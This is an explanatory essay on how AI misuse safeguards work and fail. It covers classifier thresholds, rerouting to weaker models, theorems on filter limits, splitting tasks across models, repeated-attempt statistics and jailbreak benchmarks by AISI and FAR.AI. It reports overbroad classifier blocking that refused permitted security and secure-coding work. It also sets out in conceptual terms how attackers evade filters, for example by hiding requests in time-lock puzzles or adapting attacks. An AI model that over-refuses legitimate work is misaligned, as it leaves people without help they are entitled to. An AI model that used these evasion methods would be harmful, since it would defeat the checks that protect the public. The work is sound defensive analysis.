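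Such categories are hard to turn into training labels, as the example of software flaws shows. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not the difficult ones that only it could find. A request to check code for flaws reads the same in both cases, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The right label also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

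### The safety margin and the weaker model

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, which means it sets t low in the decision rule and accepts the false positives. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, in order, it says, to make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A technique that barely gets past the classifier will usually unlock something in the margin, such as a routine scan, rather than something much more dangerous, such as ransomware. This works only if the score rises steadily with the danger. A disguise that makes a very harmful request look harmless would get it past the classifier despite the margin.

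When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's apps pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Companies that build on the model through its API get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have the weaker model answer instead. Rerouting makes each false positive less disruptive, so the developer can tolerate more of them.

Rerouting to Opus 4.8 also changes what the classifier protects, because Opus 4.8 can do a good deal of security work. In an internal test, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get models to complete short offensive tasks, with up to 400 turns and the freedom to go back after a block. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards and on 5% with Fable 5. Rerouting withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts,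 and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, did so in 88.4%.

Outside tests supported Anthropic's view that the safeguards are hard to break, with some qualifications. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. Resisting known attacks is much easier than resisting an expert who adapts, and AISI, which wrote its own jailbreaks, had one working on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get the model to finish a long one.

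Long tasks also make it harder to decide when to step in. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. By then the model may already have done useful work for an attacker. Some delay is probably unavoidable, because the early steps of breaking into a program resemble ordinary debugging.

Security professionals noticed the false positives immediately. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive security team at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche found that a request to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, although secure coding is first on Anthropic's list of benign uses.

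The blocks became more frequent after Fable 5 returned on 1 July. During the dispute that had taken it offline, Anthropic trained an additional classifier against the reported jailbreak. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. If so, the fix inconvenienced programmers and did little to improve safety. But the company was trying to get the model back online and could not easily argue for leaving a known gap open.

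Broad classifiers also make a model hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards, dropping it from second place to 94th.

### Why security is harder than weapons chemistry

Very few people have a good reason to ask an assistant how to make a nerve agent, so a classifier can block nearly everyone who asks. The remaining problem is recognising the request when someone disguises it.

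Suppose that one in every thousand people who ask for an exploit for a known flaw is an attacker, and the other 999 are testing systems that they own or have permission to test. If they all type the same words, the classifier gives them all the same score. The system then blocks 999 defenders to stop one attacker if the threshold t is below that score, and helps the attacker if t is above it. A better classifier makes no difference, because the conversation doesn't contain the information that separates the attacker from the defenders. A developer has to get that information elsewhere, for example by verifying who the user is.

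Wrongly blocking a request also does more harm in computer security than in chemistry. A chemistry student who can't get an answer about nerve agents loses very little, but a programmer who can't get help with a security flaw may leave it in place for someone else to find.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers treated biology more like weapons chemistry, blocking only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. The company decided this was no longer enough for Fable 5, because the model could help with real research, and dangerous research often involves the same steps as ordinary research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

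Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of questions that triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad. Even so, Anthropic's early figures showed no rerouting in more than 95% of sessions. The August update removed most of the blocks on everyday health and school questions, where the boundary is fairly easy to describe. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

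The cyber safeguards followed a similar course. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this drop comes from a change of policy, although the announcement presents it as a reduction in false positives. The new model may look for flaws in source code, so it now accepts requests that the old classifier correctly blocked under the old rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that the company kept a wide safety margin and that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

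## What no filter can guarantee

Classifiers like Anthropic's still miss some attacks and block some harmless work. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that any filter will always let some forbidden text through or block some permitted text. How much their theorems matter in practice depends on the assumptions they make and on how hard the remaining gaps are to find.

### Existence and cost

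Most of these theorems prove that something exists, such as a prompt that works or a text that the filter misjudges. The usual reply is that they don't show how hard it is to find, and that most security depends on this difficulty. Anyone can in principle open an encrypted file by trying every key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Some safes are rated by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools, and people buy them knowing that the expert would eventually succeed.

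*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits on one class of defences against prompt injection. It warns against reading these results as proof that defence is futile, and notes that they do not cover safety training, combinations of defences or human review.

The comparison with encryption makes AI safeguards look stronger than they are, though. Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the owner, and decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut suggest that none exists. Nobody has found a similar rule for language models, so developers have to measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. A theorem about safeguards is therefore more worrying if it also limits how difficult the defender can make an attack.

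### Rare behaviour and the right prompt

Safety training can make a behaviour very rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, a suitable prompt can make such a behaviour likely again, however rare it was.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight:

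P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

They assume that the ill-behaved source P₋ behaves badly after any prompt and that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that a sentence written by P₋ is typically at least e^β times as likely under P₋ as under the other source.

The rest is ordinary updating on evidence. The model continues a text in the manner of whichever source best explains the text so far, and each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β. After n such sentences,

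odds of the ill-behaved source = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by about 148. Its probability is about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three, and over 99% after four. If better training cuts α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only one or two more sentences. In general, a prompt of (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved source's level.

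Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common protections. Standing safety instructions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. Generating n replies and keeping the best lengthens it only by an amount that grows with log n. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies make the attack harder, which fits the lower success rates in conversations that opened with a refusal.

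The theorem assumes that the model contains a source of text that stays bad whatever follows, which is a stronger condition than a non-zero chance of a bad sentence. A model trained to return to a refusal partway through an answer may not contain such a source. The theorem also covers only the model itself, with no classifier reading the prompt. It concerns the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and correct answer to a dangerous question.

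A short prompt can still be very hard to find. The proof takes its prompt from the ill-behaved source, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained copy of Llama 2 13B as a stand-in, and about three sentences were enough to shift the original model's replies on a personality trait. That agrees with the predicted length, but the developers of closed models don't give outsiders such a copy. The work gives a good reason not to rely on rarity alone, because making a behaviour a thousand times rarer barely lengthens the prompt, but it leaves open how much work it takes to find that prompt.

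### Deciding what a text will do

A filter might catch what the model's training misses, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about meaning, such as a ban on programs that act as malware. They relied on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

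No filter can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Suppose one could. Take a harmless program, A, and write a new program that runs A and then does something harmful if A finishes. The new program does harm exactly when A finishes, so the filter could be used to tell whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

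Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are finite. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out what still holds. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only when an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. If no algorithm can, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

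The infinitely many permitted texts that a filter wrongly blocks may hardly ever occur. For any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted texts less often than that. It only has to correctly classify a finite set of texts that covers nearly all use, and it can block everything else. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists, because it can check each output against a finite list of forbidden texts. That list could be far too long to write down, and no general method can produce it for every rule. But undecidability alone doesn't show that a particular filter must perform badly or need a lot of computation.

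This result therefore holds up poorly against the reply about cost, but it does rule out a general promise of perfection. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing rules of the form "never output X" with a tolerated error rate under a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. The adversary must be stated because a filter with a low average error rate can still fail often against someone who deliberately picks the rare texts it gets wrong. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and then causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss from attacks is $1 per use, however well the filter handles everyone else.

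Perfect enforcement is sometimes possible when the harm is an action. A monitor that can intercept every action an agent takes can block all payments without predicting which programs will try to make one. This doesn't help when the harm comes from an answer that a person reads.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, for outputs of limited length, a filter has to allow every output or none if the model can apply any code and the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. A forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the reader can decode it, so any innocent-looking output could be an encoded forbidden text.

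The proof assumes a filter that judges only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result doesn't cover filters that also use the prompt, and that they did not consider methods that read the model's internal representations. Anthropic's 2026 design uses both the prompt and the internal representations. The theorem is a good argument against checking outputs in isolation, which Anthropic had already stopped doing for other reasons.

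### A filter weaker than its model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it guards can fail completely. Filters typically run on much less computing power than their models. In this case, the burden of using more resources falls on the defender, whereas the usual reply about resources assumes that it falls on the attacker.

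The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers have studied since the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that everyone else can open only after a long series of steps. The standard version starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can make the puzzle with only a few thousand multiplications, even if t is a billion. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all billion squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

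Ball and colleagues show that a harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that takes time to solve and looks like random numbers. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose their words, so an attacker can use the puzzle in place of those numbers to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the request, but a much faster filter can't solve the puzzle or detect it.

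The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and the model in the proof was designed to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They add that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts. Their argument is a fair reply to a regulator who wants a guarantee without looking inside the model, but it is weak evidence about any particular assistant. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that related work found a similar gap between filter and model in several commercial systems.

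The theorem in the published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), shows that there is some model for which a much weaker filter fails. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, because it leaves open how much filtering a given model needs. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. A probe has that access, so it can use calculations the model has already done instead of repeating them with less computing power, but it isn't guaranteed to identify what they represent.

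Even with these limits, the theorem holds up better against the objection about effort than the undecidability results do, because it describes a case where hiding a request takes little effort and finding it takes a lot.

A second theorem, about outputs, holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, provided that recognising the harm takes more work than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. When harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem is therefore more relevant to complex plans and large programs than to weapons instructions that any chemist would recognise on sight.

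In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a lower limit on harm in practice by giving several kinds of filter more and more computing power. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a real limit, because they identified harmful outputs by keywords, and some of the remaining outputs they counted may have been harmless replies that contained alarming words.

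### Harm built from harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues point out that even if a filter judged every text correctly, a user could collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. They note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots could each perform an innocent step and together poison someone.

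A user who tries to assemble a forbidden text from permitted parts has to know how the parts fit together. A model that may output single letters can in a sense be made to produce any text, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. The main obstacle is therefore knowledge, and it is greatest for the novices who need the most help.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a user can complete a harmful task by splitting it between two models. The user gives the difficult but harmless part to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. In one experiment, on 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43%, while neither managed more than about 3% alone, even when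 it split the work into the same steps.

The gain was smaller for some other pairs. Mistral 7B, a small model, completed 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Opus's help. One language model generated the tasks and another graded the results, and all the models are now old. But the main finding doesn't depend on these figures. The stronger model never has to produce anything forbidden, so making it harder to jailbreak doesn't prevent this attack.

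Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a similar approach on newer models with 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They chose questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a small model split each question into smaller, harmless-looking ones and combined the replies, the figure rose to 45–51%, depending on the method. GPT-5 still answered only about half of the smaller questions.

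Splitting helped much less with models that refused less when asked directly. OpenAI's o3-mini already answered 78% of direct questions correctly, and splitting raised this to about 82%. Some correct answers were probably guesses, and a multiple-choice question is much easier than a real project. But the test shows that a model's refusal rate on direct questions can greatly overstate how much it withholds.

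Brown and colleagues cite a real case in which a group used language models at each stage of recruitment to win remote jobs under false identities. A request for a cover letter or for practice with interview questions looks the same whether the applicant's identity is real or false.

To detect this, a defender has to look at requests together. Brown and colleagues propose safeguards that record each user's requests across conversations and block the user once enough evidence accumulates. They found the approach promising, but it depends on the user keeping the same account.

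*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a harder test for such monitors, with 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into six parts on average. The researchers tried to split the tasks so that no single part combines an ability with the details that make its use harmful. They checked this by showing each part on its own to three guard models.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that nobody can give a monitor a complete list of harmful aims in advance, and that a user can split a task among different tools and agents so that none of them receives the whole. The benchmark credits a monitor only for alarms raised within a set window, so one that flags everything early won't score well. But a monitor that waits may raise the alarm too late, as with the user whose 2,000 televisions came up only after the model had written the tool.

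Even a perfect monitor at one company can miss a harmful task if the user splits it between that company's model and another running on a private computer. The company then receives only the harmless questions, which many honest customers may also have sent.

### Facts that the text does not contain

The hardest limit to escape is that no filter can distinguish a security tester from an intruder who sends the same words, because much of the context in which people use a model never reaches it. Jones and colleagues cite an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety inherently depends on that context.

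Asking the user for more information helps only if the answer is hard to fake. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who ask for an exploit is an attacker. At first, 80% of the honest users name a contract that permits the work, and only 8% of the attackers think to invent one. About one in 10,000 users who name a contract is an attacker, so naming one is useful evidence of honesty. Once attackers learn that this works, they will all name a contract, and the share of attackers among users who do so will rise to about one in 800. That is slightly worse than the one in 1,000 if the model had never asked.

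Relying on the effort an attack requires offers little protection here, because an attacker can make a false claim in one sentence. A developer can make this harder by asking for something an attacker can't simply type, such as a login tied to a verified identity. But the login can establish that someone works for a security company, not what that person will do with the answer.

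## What persistence and scale do to a good defence

Tests of safeguards usually report how often one attempt succeeds, or how often a classifier misjudges one message. But a determined user makes many attempts, and a popular assistant handles an enormous number of messages. Even when these rates look negligible, repeated attempts can make an eventual break likely, and the classifier can raise more false alarms than anyone can review.

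### A thousand tries at one in a thousand

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is about 63%. It passes 50% at 693 attempts and 95% at about 3,000.

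Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker makes k attempts. When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on p × k, the expected number of successes. If a developer cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for about the same chance. That may be enough to stop someone who types each attempt by hand, but it is less of an obstacle to someone using software. At an assumed five cents an attempt, an attacker who previously needed 1,000 attempts would pay $500 instead of $50.

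If each answer takes an average of 1,000 tries, a project that needs 50 answers takes 50,000 tries. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to search only once, so testers of the strongest safeguards measure how much effort it takes to find one.

### Why real tries are not independent

On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt to get help with chemical misuse from GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. If every attempt independently had that chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51%. That figure isn't reliable, because 1.4% is an average over many requests and attacks, and the chance may not be the same for each.

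An average success rate can hide large differences between requests. A rate of 0.1% per try might mean that one request in ten has a 1% chance and the rest have none. After 1,000 tries at each, nearly all of that first tenth would have succeeded, so the overall figure would be about 10%, compared with 63% if every request had a 0.1% chance per try.

Similar attempts also tend to fail together. If a model gives the same refusal to a question every time, sending that question 1,000 times amounts to a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore counts N attempts as N only if they are genuinely different.

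Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In Gray Swan's November contest, messages broke a model 2.8% of the time on average. If every message had been equally likely to work, a participant who sent 100 would have had only a 6% chance of failing every time, yet about three quarters of participants never succeeded. Some of them probably gave up after a few messages, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the successful participants were more skilled or reused whatever had worked before.

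Persistence can be more effective than the formula predicts if attackers learn from refusals or share what works. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1% per try and doubles after every 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 400 tries is 78%, compared with 33% for an attacker who learns nothing. Sharing has a similar effect, because a thousand strangers who each try once and post what works pose the same problem for the developer as one very persistent attacker.

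An early attempt to measure how success grows with repetition came from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, who found that S, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N tries, roughly follows a power law, closely enough to forecast results from a tenth of the samples:

−log S = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. With the invented values a = 5 and b = 0.3, S is 0.7% after one try, 28% after 100 and 73% after 10,000. If each try had an independent 0.7% chance of success, S would be 49% after 100 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. S grows more slowly under the power law because the easy requests succeed early and the harder ones remain.

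Researchers still disagree about the exact curve relating attack success to the number of tries, N. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, and argues that an apparent change of law at very large N may only reflect the datasets' limited size. A developer who tests 100 tries per request should therefore be careful about predicting what happens after 100,000.

### A billion messages a day

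The defender also has to deal with large numbers. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. These figures are invented, but the size of the problem is realistic. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. That false-alarm rate is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifier system refused.

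True alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 999,999,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 500,000

Only about one alarm in 527 is real. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours a day, the work of some 2,100 people. If the service blocked every flagged message without review, it would turn away half a million harmless messages a day and still miss 50 harmful ones.

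The same classifier looks much better when the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, is higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break the company's harassment policy, or 86,000 in a billion. With the error rates above, a harassment classifier would raise about 81,700 true alarms and 500,000 false ones, so about one in seven would be real. OpenAI made the estimate by having the new model answer the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically. It warns that the labels may be less precise for rare behaviour, a serious limitation when estimating the base rate of weapons requests.

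A second classifier helps because it has to judge only what the first one flags. The table compares the single classifier with two hypothetical two-stage designs.

| Design | Harmful messages caught (of 1,000) | Harmless messages flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 500,000 | 1 in 527 |
| The same, plus a second stage | 855 | 5,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Looser first stage, stronger second stage | 941 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |

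In the second row, the added stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. Two dozen people could now review the alarms, but the system misses 145 harmful messages a day instead of 50.

The third design recovers most of these. Its first stage catches 99% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. This requires the stronger model to read about 10 million messages a day.

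Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. That is too optimistic, even for a pair like Anthropic's probe and classifier, whose mistakes overlap relatively little.

In OpenAI's tests on a deliberately difficult set of examples, its two-tier monitoring for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. The model may itself refuse some of the cases that the monitor misses, but with almost one in five cybersecurity cases missed, a patient attacker who keeps trying could still get through.

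Persistence also makes an attacker easier to identify. In the invented example, someone who makes 1,000 harmful attempts sets off about 950 alarms, while an ordinary user who sends 100 harmless messages a day sets off one about every 20 days. A single alarm is weak evidence against anyone, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for hundreds from one account.

### Hours of expert work

Expert attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so AISI measures how long an attack takes instead. In tests for biological misuse, it reported a rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

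The times reflect different kinds of work. On the first model, AISI used a publicly known weakness and got compliance with 98% of the harmful requests. The second required a new and complex attack, which got compliance with 89%. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop something similar. Once an attack exists, though, other people may be able to use it in minutes, so the seven hours measure only how hard the attack is to discover.

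The fortyfold rise also compares two models and is not an industry average. AISI's experts needed about 30 minutes to get past the defences of one recent model and about five hours for a recent model from another company, again for biological misuse. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much a company invests in building and testing its defences.

Davies, who works on these tests, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. He also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. A model that takes the team seven hours to break today may therefore be better defended than one that took seven hours a year earlier.

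By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to AISI, the forbidden information these jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. It also cautions that the compliance rates in its comparison may not indicate real danger, since they don't measure whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

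The pattern continued in 2026, mainly in cybersecurity. The jailbreak that AISI developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. In every round, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. Some of them allowed long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

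OpenAI let these testers see the exact wording of its policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, which a criminal would not have. An outsider would probably need longer, perhaps much longer. OpenAI worked on fixes for each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 it tested the flagship models of four companies with the same set of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

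The researchers gathered 67 known techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests stated an obviously harmful aim. The other half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team ran the full test only on combinations that did well on smaller samples.

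| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

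When an expert red-teamer chose the combinations instead of picking them at random, the share that worked universally rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini, the two weaker models. The expert's choices did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

A newer version was not always safer. Among the combinations that experts chose, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

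#### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok is an average, the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker who wants only one must also pay to check that it is reliable. Many of the 63 jailbreaks are variations on the same idea, so their number is a weaker guide to how quickly a search will succeed. Allowing for both, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a first universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These estimates exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreaks.

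That is more than the headline prices, but almost anyone could still afford it. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

The $14,000 figure needs more care, because it comes from finding nothing. If 0.3% of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time:

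0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

A search that finds none therefore gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.3%. Timm and colleagues use this kind of bound to calculate that an attacker should expect to spend at least $14,200.

This minimum depends mainly on the size of the test. It is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains and for Grok and Gemini in biology. A sample ten times as large, also with no successes, would have produced a minimum about ten times as high without the models being any stronger. The minimum also covers only combinations of these 67 techniques, so an attacker with a different idea might spend much less.

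#### The missing biology jailbreaks

None of the four models yielded a universal jailbreak for biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore wrong to suggest that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain.

The result fits AISI's finding that developers defend biology more heavily than most other subjects, but the grading may also have contributed. The team checked its automated graders against 600 responses that people had labelled. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share in the main test, a technique that worked every time would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% it needed to count.

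The ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that the threshold could be reached. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of real successes. Across all domains, they missed 24% of real successes and counted 2% of failures as successes, so FAR.AI's totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

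The researchers judged whether answers were specific and relevant but did not check their accuracy. They cite evidence that strong models lose little quality when jailbroken, and argue that any such loss could not explain differences this large between models. Their argument seems right for the ranking, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from the answers.

FAR.AI describes its benchmark as a minimum standard. A model that fails it can be broken with techniques that other companies already know how to stop. Two models passed, which shows only that they resisted one set of common attacks.

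### Old attacks and new ones

FAR.AI also ran its 1,500 combinations against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although AISI had found one in six hours. FAR.AI again found none in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found at least one in every round of its testing.

Timing is part of the explanation, since OpenAI had changed its safeguards in response to AISI's findings before FAR.AI began. AISI's inside view of the safeguards also helped. A more basic difference is that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, whereas AISI's experts could study each refusal and change their approach. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

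At an assumed $300 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,800, far below FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum for a model that passed. The two figures measure different things, and a company that quoted only the larger one would mislead readers about its security.

Fixed tests favour the defender because their attacks are older than the defence. Developers train their models and classifiers on attacks they find in papers and forums, so testing on those attacks, or on close variants, makes the defence look stronger than it is. A real attacker arrives after the defence is built and can concentrate on whatever it still lets through.

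Suppose 40 published attacks work on a model, and its developer adds a filter that recognises all of them. When the same 40 attacks are tried again, their success rate is 0%. But if an attacker can produce new variations, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the same filter, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 95%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Image recognition had the same problem in the 2010s, when researchers repeatedly announced defences against doctored pictures and others broke them with attacks designed for the purpose. In a simple case from 2023, Shen and colleagues found that modest rewording revived jailbreaks that ChatGPT had learned to resist.

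Adapting an attack no longer depends entirely on people. Timm and colleagues note that automated attack search can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, including those with deployed classifiers, although it costs much more than trying fixed attacks.

Developers can use automation to find weaknesses before attackers do. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI, to search for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, close to the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them.

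The fall from 10.0% to zero is worthwhile because that attack no longer works. But the result covers only a known attack, and AISI was finding other universal jailbreaks during the same period. To find out how much the whole system has improved, a developer has to search for attacks again on the repaired version.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released after FAR.AI's comparison, by checking that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked and running new rounds of automated attacks with its latest tools. It reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks.

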